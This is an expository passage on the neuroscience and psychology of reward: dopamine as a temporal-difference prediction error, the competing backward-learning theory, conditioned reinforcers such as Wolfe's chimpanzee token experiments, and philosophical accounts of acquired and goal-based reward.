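Researchers have to search for the reward signal in an animal, whereas a programmer can print it out in a simulation. Many have looked among the neurons that release dopamine. These neurons lie in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared recordings from these neurons with the temporal-difference error. The match was close enough to shape most later work on dopamine.

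### Recordings from monkeys

In the experiment, a monkey learns to touch a lever when a small light comes on, and gets a drop of fruit juice for doing so. An electrode records the impulses of a single dopamine neuron.

Before training, most of these neurons fire a short burst just after the juice arrives. After several days, the monkey reaches for the lever as soon as it sees the light. The neurons now fire their burst at the light and no longer respond to the juice. If the monkey makes a mistake and gets no juice, their firing drops well below its usual rate when the juice would have come. That moment is more than a second after the light, and no other event marks it, so the monkey's brain must be keeping time. In other experiments, juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst again.

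Each of these effects appeared in 55% to 80% of the neurons. A small piece of apple produced the same burst as juice, while a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not. Unfamiliar stimuli also set off bursts, though usually only the first few times. This could be because novelty is itself a primary reward, or because the neurons respond to anything that catches the animal's attention.

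### The same trial in numbers

Schultz and colleagues explained the pattern with the formula from the corridor example, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). For this calculation, the juice is worth 1 and the trial has three events: the light comes on, a pause begins, and the juice arrives. The light comes without warning, so the value of the time before it stays at zero. The trial is short, so γ can be 1. As before, the estimates start at zero and move by half of each error.

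| Trial | δ when the light comes on | δ when the pause begins | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fifth | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After full training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After full training, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, nothing predicts the juice, so its arrival gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. This raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the pause gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. By the third trial, the light has a value of 0.25, so it also gives an error. After full training, the light and the pause are both worth 1. The light then gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not come, the last error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

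The first row corresponds to the burst at the juice, and the last two correspond to the burst at the light and the dip. The rows in between show a further prediction, that the error moves backward through the pause during training. Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine does this.

The model also applies to learned rewards. Suppose a monkey learns that one light leads to a second light, which leads to juice. If the experimenter then leaves out the second light, the model predicts that dopamine firing will drop when that light was due, even before the juice is due.

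The 1997 simulation kept a separate estimate for every time step after the light to get the timing right. Schultz and colleagues admitted that neuroscientists knew virtually nothing about how the brain represents these steps. Much of the later dispute is about the assumption that the brain represents time in this way.

### The error is not the reward

On the first trial, r and δ are both 1 when the juice arrives, so a recording from an untrained monkey cannot show which one the neurons track. After training, r is still 1 when the juice arrives, but δ is zero, and the neurons do not respond. When the light comes on, r is zero but δ is 1, and the neurons fire. The dopamine signal therefore matches the error, not the reward signal. It combines primary and secondary reward in a single quantity, so it is impossible to tell from a burst alone which of them caused it.

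This complicates the proposed match between machine and animal reward. In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues write that reward signals are always generated inside the animal, "for example, by its dopamine system". If "reward signal" means r, the example conflicts with the 1997 account, in which dopamine neurons receive r and output δ. The confusion probably arises because "critic" changed meaning. Dopamine could represent the output of Barto's 1995 critic, which was δ, but not the output of the critic in the later papers, which is r. Neurons that compute δ use learned values, so in the later diagram they belong inside the agent, with the adaptive critic.

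If dopamine carried the reward r, extra dopamine during a meal should make the food seem better, whereas if it carries the prediction error δ, the animal should learn as though the food had been a surprise. In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) comment on an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. They conclude that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, and not simply by changing how much the reward seems to be worth.

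### Where the reward signal enters

If dopamine neurons compute δ, they must receive r as an input. In the 1997 model, two inputs converge on the ventral tegmental area, one for r and one for the change in predicted reward, and the neurons add them. The model does not explain where r comes from.

Reward has no sensory receptors of its own, so researchers cannot trace it inward from a receptor, as they can trace vision from the retina. Schultz distinguishes the juice's value from its intensity and surprise, which affect attention. Only value counts as reward in the strict sense, and researchers have to infer it from what the animal approaches and chooses.

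The clearest evidence that r and the prediction reach dopamine neurons separately comes from mice. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to expect water after an odour. They then used a drug to silence neurons in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum. Dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and much more to the water that followed it, but their response to unexpected water did not change. The formula gives the same result if V is removed and r is kept. In the fully trained row of the table, the error at the cue then falls from 1 towards 0 and the error at the reward rises from 0 towards 1. The accumbens therefore seems to supply much of the prediction, while r arrives by another route, which the experiment does not identify.

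### A circuit that subtracts

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether this circuit could produce the whole pattern without natural reward. They modified dopamine neurons so that light from an implanted fibre would make them release dopamine in the accumbens. They adjusted the flash for each mouse to match the effect of a drop of water, then gave it after one odour on 75% of trials and never after a second odour. In the formula, adding a fixed amount to δ has the same effect as delivering a reward of that size, so the flash could stand in for r.

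Over days of training, dopamine in five mice began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the flash did not come. The response to an expected flash also shrank. Three control mice, whose neurons did not respond to the light, showed none of these changes. The learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest they were small because the flash affected too small an area, on only one side of the brain, or because natural rewards supply something the flash did not.

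Their next experiment is more convincing. During training, the response to the odour had grown in one type of accumbens neuron, the D1 neurons. These neurons did not respond to the flash itself, so they behaved like V. In untrained mice, the researchers made the D1 neurons fire in chosen patterns and measured dopamine. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dropped when the stimulation ended, as δ does when value goes up and down. During long, steady stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its resting level.

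This last detail matches the mouse standing still in square 3 of the corridor, where the value is high but unchanging and each step gives an error of −0.1. A circuit that only detected change would have returned to its resting level. From the size of the drop, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward loses almost half its value with each second of delay. Estimates from two earlier mouse studies were 0.56 and about 0.9. Because the mice were untrained, the subtraction seems to be built into the circuit.

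The experimenters supplied the reward in this work, so it does not explain where r comes from. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, who praises the study in Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. In the same article, another neuroscientist, Kauê Costa, notes that the researchers measured changes in the mice's faces but did not show that the stimulation changed the animals' choices.

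### Learning backward from the reward

In the main rival theory, dopamine has a different role. In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns forward, from how often a reward follows a cue. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that it learns backward, by checking after each reward whether the cue came before it. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if a light comes on 100 times and juice follows 10 of those times, but never comes without the light, the forward association is 10% and the backward association is 100%.

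In this theory, called ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as worth explaining. Some events, such as the taste of sugar, have this status from the start, and others gain it when the animal learns that they lead to an event that already has it. The animal compares how often a cue precedes a reward with how often it would by chance, then converts the result into a prediction of whether a reward will follow the cue, which can guide behaviour.

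Jeong and colleagues tested the two theories in eleven ways. They measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where evidence for the error account had been strongest. The table lists six of the tests.

| What the mice experienced | What the error account predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Their first drops of sugar water, at random times | The response to each drop shrinks slightly with experience | It grew in every mouse |
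| The same drops after shorter or longer waits | A larger response after a short wait | A larger response after a long wait |
| A permanent change in the delay between a sound and sugar water, from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the sound shrinks | No significant change |
| No more sugar water after the sound | The response to the sound disappears as the mice stop licking | It lasted well after they had stopped |
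| A second sound before the first one's sugar water had come | A dip at the second sound | A rise, though a smaller one |
| Two cues before sugar water, with dopamine neurons suppressed from the second cue onward | No learning about the first cue | Every mouse learned |

The first result seems the most damaging. A mouse that has never had sugar water in the laboratory cannot predict it, so δ should start near its maximum. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably did not have to learn to like it. Jeong and colleagues also looked for the backward movement of the error through the pause and did not find it. Amo and colleagues had reported it earlier the same year, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

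In another test, the dopamine response to the sound had peaked by the time the mice began to lick in anticipation, although under the error account the two were expected to develop together. This is weaker evidence, because the formula does not specify what makes a mouse lick. Researchers usually assume that licking reflects V. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that dopamine also drives such responses directly.

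### What counts as a state

A defender of the error account can reply that the predictions in the table depend on how the animal divides its experience into states. The juice calculation fixed the value of the time before the light at zero and gave the pause its own estimate. With other choices, the same formula produces different errors. Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every such choice, but they see this as a fault in the theory, because a theory that allows any choice of states cannot be refuted.

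*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* describes an experiment that tests both theories. Mice learned that a cue led to a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue decreased. When another cue came before the extra rewards, neither changed. This difference is hard to explain with ANCCR, because in both conditions many rewards come without the original cue. A temporal-difference model reproduces both results if it has a suitable representation of the time between trials. The researchers first designed this representation by hand, which is open to the complaint about unlimited freedom, but artificial neural networks trained with temporal-difference errors learned a similar one.

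Supporters of backward learning have since produced two results that the standard theory did not predict. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, paired a tone with sugar water every minute for some mice and every ten minutes for others. The first group needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in response to the tone, and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The formula for δ allows this, because the fraction by which V moves can take any value, but the standard theory doesn't explain why that fraction should be ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer. Backward learning explains this, because it happens at rewards and depends on how often they come.

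The other result concerns forgetting. When a reward stops following a cue, animals stop responding to the cue but relearn quickly if the reward returns, so some memory must survive. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones each led to sugar water half of the time, then stopped rewarding one tone. Some mice then heard only that tone, and they relearned it within a few trials when the rewards resumed. Others kept getting sugar water after the second tone. Of these mice, 40% never relearned the first tone, and the rest relearned it as slowly as they had originally learned it.

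The researchers conclude that rewards without the first tone erased the mice's memory of it. When they suppressed dopamine neurons during those rewards, the memory survived. In another group, the rewards came days after the mice had stopped responding to the first tone, and relearning was still slow. Some models based on prediction errors can reproduce part of this pattern by having the animal infer that it is in a new situation, but the delayed erasure is hard to explain this way.

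Other evidence favours the view that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. Several alternative theories hold that dopamine controls how fast an animal learns. In *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) studied rats that learned faster or slower depending on how uncertain they were, and found no corresponding difference in dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

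Together, the results make the simple version of the error account, with a fixed set of moments after each cue, hard to defend as a complete theory. The finding that a circuit in the mouse brain performs the subtraction still stands. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, accepts that finding but tells Mesa that it does not "totally rule out" the rival account, which also involves comparing the present with the recent past.

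### Signals about more than value

The error in the formula is a single number, which concerned Schultz and colleagues in 1997. A burst that is the same for apple and juice does not indicate which of them was better than expected, so an animal relying on it alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. The researchers supposed that other parts of the brain identify the reward and that dopamine supplies only the teaching signal.

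Later experiments suggest that dopamine also helps animals learn facts that have no value attached. In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) studied how animals learn that one neutral stimulus follows another. No reward is present and neither stimulus has value, so every term in the formula is zero and δ should be too. Yet suppressing dopamine neurons at the transition between the stimuli prevented the learning. Activating the neurons enabled animals to learn the link in a version of the task where they would normally have failed.

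Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. Animals still learned about the particular reward, unless the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, gave rats two cues that predicted two different foods, and also delivered one of the foods without a cue. The rats became less likely to approach after the cue for that food. A single running total of value would not connect the free food with the cue that predicted it.

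Dopamine may also help the brain represent how much rewards vary. According to *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, neurons in the mouse striatum encode the variance of an expected reward as well as its average. Destroying their dopamine inputs disrupted the information about variance but left the average intact. This extends the reinforcement learning account of dopamine, since some reinforcement learning programs also learn the full range of possible rewards. The work on neutral stimuli challenges that account more. Dopamine may still signal prediction errors, but they would be about what happens next in general, so "reward prediction error" would be too narrow a name.

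### Ramps

Dopamine in the striatum sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it already knows about. This looks more like V, which rises from 0.81 to 1 along the corridor, than like δ, which should be zero at every step once the mouse has learned the route. But when experimenters suddenly move a mouse forward in a virtual corridor, dopamine jumps briefly, and it jumps more after a longer move, as a signal for a change in value should.

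Ramps could still be errors if the brain estimates value in two ways, slowly from experience, as in the corridor example, and quickly from a mental map of how far away the food is. Write M for the estimate from the map. If the value of the new state is the average of both estimates, but the value subtracted is the slow one alone, then

δ = r + γ × ½(M(s′) + V(s′)) − V(s)

Suppose the mouse knows the map but V is still zero everywhere. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, on entering square 2, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on entering square 3, so the error rises as the mouse approaches the food. As V gets closer to M, the ramp should disappear. In mice that run the same track for long enough, ramps fade, and they return when the rewards change places.

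This explanation leaves out the effect of the time between trials. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, saw ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trials. ANCCR can also produce ramps, so their existence does not show which theory is correct.

### Is the brain a reinforcement learner?

Some neuroscientists object to describing the brain in terms of reinforcement learning, and how much they disagree with their colleagues depends on how the term is defined. Psychologists used it before computer scientists did. Broadly defined, reinforcement learning is any learning in which an action's consequences make it more or less likely to be repeated. The brain learns this way, but so does a headless cockroach, which can learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock. Saying that the brain does reinforcement learning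 in this broad sense therefore implies nothing about value functions or dopamine.

Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, uses a more specific sense, in which a single number guides learning and the learner acts to get the most reward in the long run. Niv treats the dopamine error as evidence that the brain contains such a signal, but also reviews learning that may not need it, such as learning to act towards a particular goal. Naoshige Uchida, the senior researcher on the Campbell study, also tells Mesa that the group does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors "or even dopamine".

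Critics usually have a narrower sense in mind, in which the brain would have to maximise an exponentially discounted sum like the one in the corridor example. They also object to the suggestion that reward is a thing in the world, but the redrawn diagram already addresses this by placing the critic inside the organism. Evidence supports their objection to exponential discounting. With a fixed γ, each extra second of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, whereas people and animals typically discount steeply over the first moments and less steeply after that. Campbell and colleagues suggest that many neurons, each with its own γ, could together produce this pattern, but they have not tested the idea.

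The theories of forward and backward learning predict different dopamine responses to the same drop of sugar water, so the choice of definition does not settle the dispute between them. That dispute matters less for the distinction between primary and secondary reward. ANCCR rejects the standard account of how a cue acquires its power, but it also starts with events that are meaningful to an untrained animal, such as the taste of sugar, and explains how others become meaningful through learning.

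## Cues and tokens: rewards that animals learn

Both theories of dopamine accept that an animal can learn to find a cue rewarding. The standard test has two stages. First, a rat repeatedly sees a light and then gets food, until the light alone makes it salivate or run to the food cup. The experimenter then gives the rat a new lever that turns on the light but delivers no food. Rats press it repeatedly anyway, so the light has become a secondary reward, or conditioned reinforcer.

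### Why a rat works for a light

The formula for δ predicts this pressing. Suppose the light has a learned value of 1, being at the lever has a value of 0, and γ is 1. As with the trained monkey that got no juice, δ is positive when the cue appears and negative when the reward doesn't follow. Here it is 1 when the light comes on and −1 when no food arrives. The first error makes the rat more likely to press again. The second lowers the value of the light, but in this simple method it doesn't directly make the rat less likely to press, because the press is already over.

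The light should therefore lose its power gradually. In *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how animals and people acquire new rewards, Rigoli (2025) uses a common formula for this kind of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the value of the light at presentation t, R(t) is the value of whatever food follows it, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, the fraction of each error that is added to the light's value. Without food, R is zero, and each presentation multiplies the light's value by 1 − α. If α is 0.1, twenty presentations reduce a value of 1 to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

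Meanwhile the lever gains value because it leads to the light. If each press counts as a separate trial, the numbers are:

| Press | Value of the light before the press | Value of the lever before the press | δ when the light comes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3rd | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 10th | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 20th | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.15 |

The first nine presses strengthen the habit of pressing, and every press after the tenth weakens it. In general, the turning point comes at press number 1/α, where α is the learning rate, so a rat that learns more slowly should keep pressing for longer.

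A cue can also become rewarding without any food, by signalling that something bad will not happen. If one sound in a chamber precedes a shock worth −1 and another, equally common sound precedes nothing, waiting in the chamber is worth −0.5. The safe sound raises that value to 0, a prediction error of +0.5, so the animal should be willing to work for it. Rigoli cites experiments in which animals prefer options that produce such a safety signal. Conversely, pigeons avoided an option that added a stimulus they had learned to associate with no food.

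### Poker chips for chimpanzees

The secondary reward that people know best is money. Its closest animal equivalent comes from John Wolfe's experiments at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology, published in 1936 and described in Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947). Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to put white poker chips into a vending machine that delivered one grape per chip. Before the training, the chimpanzees found the chips less interesting than toys. Afterwards they scrambled for them and stole them from each other. Brass slugs also fitted the slot but produced no grapes, and within a few days all the chimpanzees could tell the difference.

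Wolfe then built a second machine with a heavy handle. Each lift produced a grape at first, and later a chip that the chimpanzee could spend afterwards. The chimpanzees worked as readily for chips as for grapes, but did not work for slugs. One male, Velt, worked well if he could spend each chip immediately but stopped when he had to wait an hour. Two others, Moos and Bimba, kept working for chips they couldn't spend until the next day. Moos once earned 185 chips within ten minutes by lifting the 18-pound handle.

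The results so far fit the value function. The chip predicts a grape, getting a chip produces a positive prediction error, and brass slugs predict nothing. Velt's strike resembles a steep discount on later reward. But other results suggest that the chimpanzees also knew what the chips were for. When Moos started with no chips, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips first, he lifted it 13 times, and repeated tests gave similar results. If each chip had a fixed stored value, Moos should have worked as hard for the 31st as for the first.

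Wolfe later added blue chips that could be exchanged for two grapes, red chips for a drink of water, and yellow chips for a ride back to the home cage on the experimenter's shoulders. Thirsty chimpanzees chose red chips over white and blue ones. A female called Bula was exchanging blue chips for grapes when the experimenter put a white rat on the floor. She edged around it, grabbed a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped on the experimenter's back. Her behaviour makes sense if she treated the chip as a means of leaving, whereas a single average value for yellow chips cannot explain why she wanted one at that moment.

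For one monkey, though, exchanging things may have become rewarding in itself. Trader, a capuchin from the San Diego zoo, learned a similar system in which green chips bought bread. He wouldn't eat the bread, but he still handed in a green chip now and then. Sometimes he even offered yellow chips, which bought nothing, usually after eating a lot of his favourite food. But when an experimenter kept accepting what he offered without giving him a peanut, Trader screamed and beat the floor with his heels, so he can't have been trading only for the sake of it.

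Later researchers read Wolfe's results more cautiously than the magazine did. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite them as showing that chimpanzees can use tokens as secondary rewards, responding to a token much as they do to the food it buys. Some writers had treated the chips as symbols and taken the experiment as a sign of higher mental processes. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner responded by training a rat to behave similarly, as he recalls in *Cumulative Record*. The rat's behaviour shows that the basic exchange doesn't require chimpanzee intelligence, although it doesn't explain Bula's choice of chip.

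Skinner also proposed that money is especially powerful because people have experienced it with many primary rewards. According to Rigoli, experiments have given this idea modest support at best. Rigoli proposes instead that money is powerful because it works in many places, but nobody has tested this explanation systematically.

### Spoiling the food

An animal may want a secondary reward, such as Bula's yellow chip or Trader's green one, only because it expects something else to follow, or the reward may have acquired a value of its own. To find out which is true when a rat presses a lever for a light that has signaled food, experimenters make the food unappealing after the rat has learned about the light but before it gets the lever.

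*Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a cue predicted sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so that they no longer wanted the sugar water. The rats nevertheless pressed a lever for the cue, which suggests that they did not value it only as a route to sugar water.

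Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, ran a similar experiment with eleven rats. During two to three weeks of training, a 30-second cue preceded three flavoured sugar pellets. Some rats then repeatedly ate the pellets in their home cages, each time followed immediately by an injection of lithium chloride, until they refused the pellets. The rest received the same pellets and injections on different days, so they kept their appetite for the pellets. For the test, the researchers replaced the food cup with a lever and a chain. One produced the cue for one second after every two responses on average, and the other produced a control cue.

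Both groups worked more for the cue that had predicted pellets, and spoiling the pellets made no detectable difference. A null result from eleven rats is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the earlier study, and the same result appeared in twelve healthy control rats in a second experiment. In those twelve, the preference for the cue grew over three days even though no food ever came. This rise is still compatible with the decay described above if the rats learned slowly, since a learning rate of 0.01 would put the turning point at the hundredth press. The cue also lasted only one second, instead of the earlier thirty, which may have slowed its extinction.

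The same paper contains a result that the value function does not predict. Five other rats learned that light A led to one flavour of pellet, say banana, and light B to another, say grape, which they liked equally. The researchers then added a sound to each light, X to A and Y to B, and gave banana pellets after both combinations. Light A already predicted banana, so the rats had nothing to learn about X. Light B predicted grape, so the rats learned that Y predicted banana, even though banana was no better than the pellet they expected.

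The pellet after B and Y is worth exactly what B had led the rat to expect, so by the formula the error is zero and Y should gain no value. Yet the rats worked for Y about as much as for A, and much more than for X. They must have been working for Y because of the particular food it brought to mind. In a related study from the same laboratory, spoiling that food completely stopped healthy rats from working for this kind of cue. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, didn't work for this kind of cue either, but they worked normally for an ordinary cue.

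So a cue can reward an animal in at least two ways. It may have a general value that it keeps even when the food goes bad, or it may remind the animal of a specific food and lose its appeal when that food does. Only the general value corresponds to V. The specific kind of reward resembles the learning about neutral stimuli in which dopamine also seems to be involved, because both concern what will happen next rather than how good it will be.

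### A cue for a cue

A secondary reward can create another secondary reward. In a second-order conditioning experiment that Rigoli describes, animals first learned that a light predicted food. They then heard a tone before the light, without any food, and began to respond to the tone as well. The formula explains this because when the light follows the tone, δ is 0 + V(light) − V(tone), which is positive as long as the light has the higher value.

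The experimenter, Robert Rescorla, then spoiled the food. The animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone, although they had learned about the tone only through the light. Stored values would produce this result, because the tone would have taken its value from the light's value during training and kept it regardless of what later happened to the food. In a similar experiment, rats learned to fear one cue that predicted electric shock and a second cue that predicted the first. When the experimenters repeatedly presented the first cue without shock, the rats stopped fearing it but still feared the second.

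The result for the light is harder to explain, because its stored value should also have survived. That apparently happened for the rats in Parkinson's study, which kept pressing for a cue whose food had made them sick. The difference may lie in which behaviour the experimenters measured. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* compares two responses to a cue that predicts sugar water. Some rats mostly approach the cue, while others mostly go to where the sugar water arrives. After the sugar water had made them sick, rats continued to approach the cue but became less inclined to visit the delivery site. Approaching the cue, or working to see it, seems to rely more on a stored value, whereas going to collect something depends on still wanting it.

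Nobody has yet combined the two designs by spoiling the food and then letting animals press a lever for the tone. If animals rely on stored values, they should press the lever.

### Is the light now an end in itself?

Rigoli goes further and concludes from these experiments that the light has become an end in itself. In this account, animals and people decide by planning, which combines beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes with a reward function that gives each outcome a number. A person looking for a snack might give the fridge a zero and the chocolate inside it a ten. Anything with a nonzero number is an end, so the chocolate is an end and the fridge is only a means. Food and pain have nonzero numbers because of evolution, and Rigoli calls them innate incentives. A light that has been followed by food becomes an acquired incentive once its stored value, learned through conditioning,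 enters the reward function used in planning.

Rigoli uses "reward function" to mean a list of what the decision-maker wants. Learning could change this list without changing the source of the training signal. In the corridor example, the term had a different meaning, and the agent's learning did not change the reward function.

Even less is needed to explain the experiments with spoiled food. Parkinson's rats got sick after drinking sugar water, with no cue present. In temporal-difference learning, a cue's value, V, changes only when the animal meets the cue and finds out what follows. V was therefore still at its old level when the rats first pressed the lever, so the press produced a positive prediction error. The experiment rules out the idea that rats work for a cue only because they want its food. But a stored value that has not yet been updated explains the result just as well as the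 cue having become an end in itself.

Rigoli responds to the objection that stored values, by definition, cannot be part of a reward function. He argues that such a definition would rule out in advance any learning of the reward function. This is a fair reply to an objection about definitions, but it doesn't show that the animal has come to value the light for its own sake.

The two readings differ in what should happen once the light stops predicting anything. An experimenter could repeat Parkinson's procedure but show half the rats the light twenty times, followed by nothing, before giving any of them the lever. If the light has only a stored value and α is 0.1, that value will have fallen to 0.12, and those rats should press much less than the others. If the light has become an end in itself, as food is, the extra presentations should make no difference.

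Existing evidence favours the stored value, because secondary rewards extinguish, as Rigoli acknowledges. Rigoli adds that an extinguished response to a cue often returns in a different chamber or after time has passed, so the cue may keep some hidden value. Researchers have not systematically studied whether this also happens when animals work for a cue. Even if it does, the animal could have stored a separate value for the light in each chamber.

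Rigoli's claim about planning needs its own experiment. Rats would first learn that a lever turns on a light and a chain turns on a tone, while neither cue means anything to them. With the lever and chain out of reach, they would then get food after the light and nothing after the tone. The experimenter would spoil the food and finally bring back the lever and chain, now disconnected. The readings predict different choices:

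| What guides the rat | Lever or chain? |
|---|---|
| Stored values, with no planning | No preference, since neither action has ever produced a positive error |
| Planning, with food as the only end | No preference for the lever, since it leads to spoiled food |
| Planning, with a value attached to the light | The lever |

Another group of rats, given unspoiled food, would show whether rats can plan through this series of events at all. If rats preferred the lever after the food was spoiled, that would support Rigoli's second step, in which animals use the stored value to plan. Researchers would still need the earlier test to determine whether that value is a fading prediction or a lasting goal.

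Rigoli suggests that acquired ends evolved because planning all the way to a primary reward is too complicated. A chess player cannot calculate every line to checkmate, and someone who treats money as worth having needn't work out each time what it will buy. But a value function provides the same shortcut, because a player can judge a position as promising and stop calculating there without treating it as an end. We therefore cannot tell from the usefulness of shortcuts whether animals have acquired ends or only a value function.

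### Wanting what others want

Everything so far fits a two-part scheme in which evolution supplies some rewards and the animal learns what predicts them. Goals that people pick up by watching others fit this scheme less well.

In an experiment that Rigoli describes, children aged three to five did a task in which each correct answer earned a plastic disc. The discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to earn them. The children who had watched did better when they next worked for discs, although no one had given them food, praise or anything else along with the discs.

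Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning, in which one person works out what another is pursuing and starts to pursue it too. *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* tests whether the other child is necessary. Three preschoolers sat beside an empty chair. In front of the chair was a cup of strings or toothpicks that they were not allowed to have. The strings and toothpicks did not become rewarding under this procedure, but they did when another child sat in the chair. Being refused the items was therefore not enough, though three children are a small sample.

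Other evidence for imitated goals has simpler explanations. In one study, adults chose on behalf of a stranger between a small payment soon and a larger one later, and their own preferences then shifted towards the stranger's. But the stranger's approval or disapproval of each choice may have acted as a reward or punishment. In another study, people preferred a picture more after seeing someone else choose it. The pictures predicted money, so people may have learned only that the chosen picture paid better.

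Albert Bandura's studies of imitation are ambiguous too. Children who had watched an adult attack a doll later attacked it, even when no one had rewarded the adult. Some psychologists attribute such imitation to automatic copying of movements, and others to a wish to bond with the person copied. Rigoli doubts both explanations in this case, because the children attacked the doll later and in a non-social setting. They may have adopted the goal of damaging the doll, or they may have learned that hitting a doll is fun or allowed.

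The discs are the strongest case because the children had never seen them lead to anything. Rigoli concludes that the children wanted the discs as ends. That conclusion may be premature, because a child who sees others getting discs could reasonably guess that discs are useful. Children may also have a built-in liking for having what other children have, which would make the disc a means to a social primary reward, as in the old scheme. But on the first explanation, the disc's value comes from an inference about what other people want. The formula for δ can't account for that because it changes the value of a state only when the learner has been there.

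This way of acquiring rewards may also be uncommon among animals. In *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, rats watched a trained rat respond to a light that predicted food. Watching did not teach them to associate the light with food, even when they could see the food, but it did affect their behavior once their own training began. By contrast, *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* reports that macaques learned what tokens were worth by watching people. But those tokens led to a reward for the person, so the monkeys may have learned only a new way to get something they already wanted.

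### Goals that people set for themselves

Some cognitive scientists go further and argue that people set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. On this view, reward in a person is the satisfaction of a goal, such as proving a theorem, treating someone fairly or seeing one's children do well. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares this goal-based view with "nativism", the view that reward consists of innate signals triggered by things such as food, sex and injury. Nativism is essentially what Singh and colleagues propose, without their emphasis on play and curiosity.

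The goal-based view is attractive because it avoids a problem with the idea that only innate signals are rewards. If that idea were right, science and love would seem to matter to people only as ways of getting more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly. Yet people regard that sort of behaviour as a problem and can resist it. De Font-Reaulx gives compulsive phone scrolling as a mild example.

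But the goal-based view has trouble explaining where goals come from. People acquire new goals, presumably by learning, and learning needs a standard for judging some results better than others. An ultimate goal was supposed to provide that standard. If a person learned to care about mathematics because it served an earlier goal, that goal needs explaining too, and so on. The regress can stop at something people want without having learned to want it. But that would be a primary reward, and the love of mathematics would start to look like an elaborate secondary reward.

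The goal-based view also faces the problem that led Singh and colleagues to place the critic outside the agent. If people chose their own rewards, they could simply reward themselves for counting to ten. People can't do this, so something other than choice must determine which goals are rewarding to reach. De Font-Reaulx adds that tasting calories and proving a theorem play such different roles in the mind that a single notion of reward is unlikely to cover both.

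### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposes that both views mistakenly assign reward two roles. In a standard learning program, the reward signal both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to maximise. In people, according to de Font-Reaulx, the innate signal only teaches. It provides evidence about what the mind tries to maximise, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value and which the mind cannot observe directly.

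The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, a reward signal changes how much a person values cheese, but that value is not about the signal. A button that produced the signal directly would then be like an optical illusion, which people can discount when they know how it works.

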